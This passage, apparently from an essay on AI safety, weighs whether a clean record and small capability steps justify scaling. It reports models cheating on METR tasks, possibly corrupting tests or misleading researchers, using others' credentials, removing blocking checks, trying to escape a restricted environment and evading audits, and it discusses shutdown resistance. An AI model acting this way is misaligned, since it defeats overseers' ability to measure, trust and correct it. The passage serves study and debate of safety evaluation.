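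The supporters' case also requires developers to know how large each step is, and METR could not establish this for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A developer who cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth cannot be confident that the step from the previous model was small.

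The steps may also stop being independent checks on one another. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI. According to the safety card, such a model could alter test results, supply poor training data or mislead researchers about experiments, all in ways that might look like ordinary work. If reviewers missed this, the developer would judge the next model using evidence that the previous one had corrupted.

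OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment. The company says in *How we measure alignment* that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It has also said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good record and a small step are enough by themselves, though they do not commit OpenAI to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion.

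The critics' evidence is also limited. Their argument gives reasons why good behaviour might not last, but no one can use it to estimate how likely a given model is to have dangerous goals or at what level of ability people would lose control. It matters little for an acne app or a driverless taxi. Those systems can kill or injure people, which no one can reverse, but the company can still withdraw the product and learn from what happened. The argument matters most for agents that can change their own monitoring, write the tests for their successors or obtain passwords that nobody meant to give them. Developers have good reason to grant those abilities last, and to require more evidence than a clean record before they do.

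Some of that evidence can come from deliberately trying to provoke the worst behaviour in a contained setting. OpenAI uses other AI agents, given large amounts of computing power, as auditors. They repeatedly change a model's task and surroundings to find failures that would be too serious to risk in real use. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to get out of a restricted environment to recover lost data. These audits cover situations that have not come up in ordinary use, but they are less informative about a model that recognises it is being audited.

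Bensinger reports that OpenAI has also told two members of the US House of Representatives that it is developing automated shutdown for its models. People could correct more failures with automated shutdown, if it works on a model that is trying to avoid it. OpenAI could test this in a sealed environment by instructing a model to resist being shut down and measuring how often the model succeeds.
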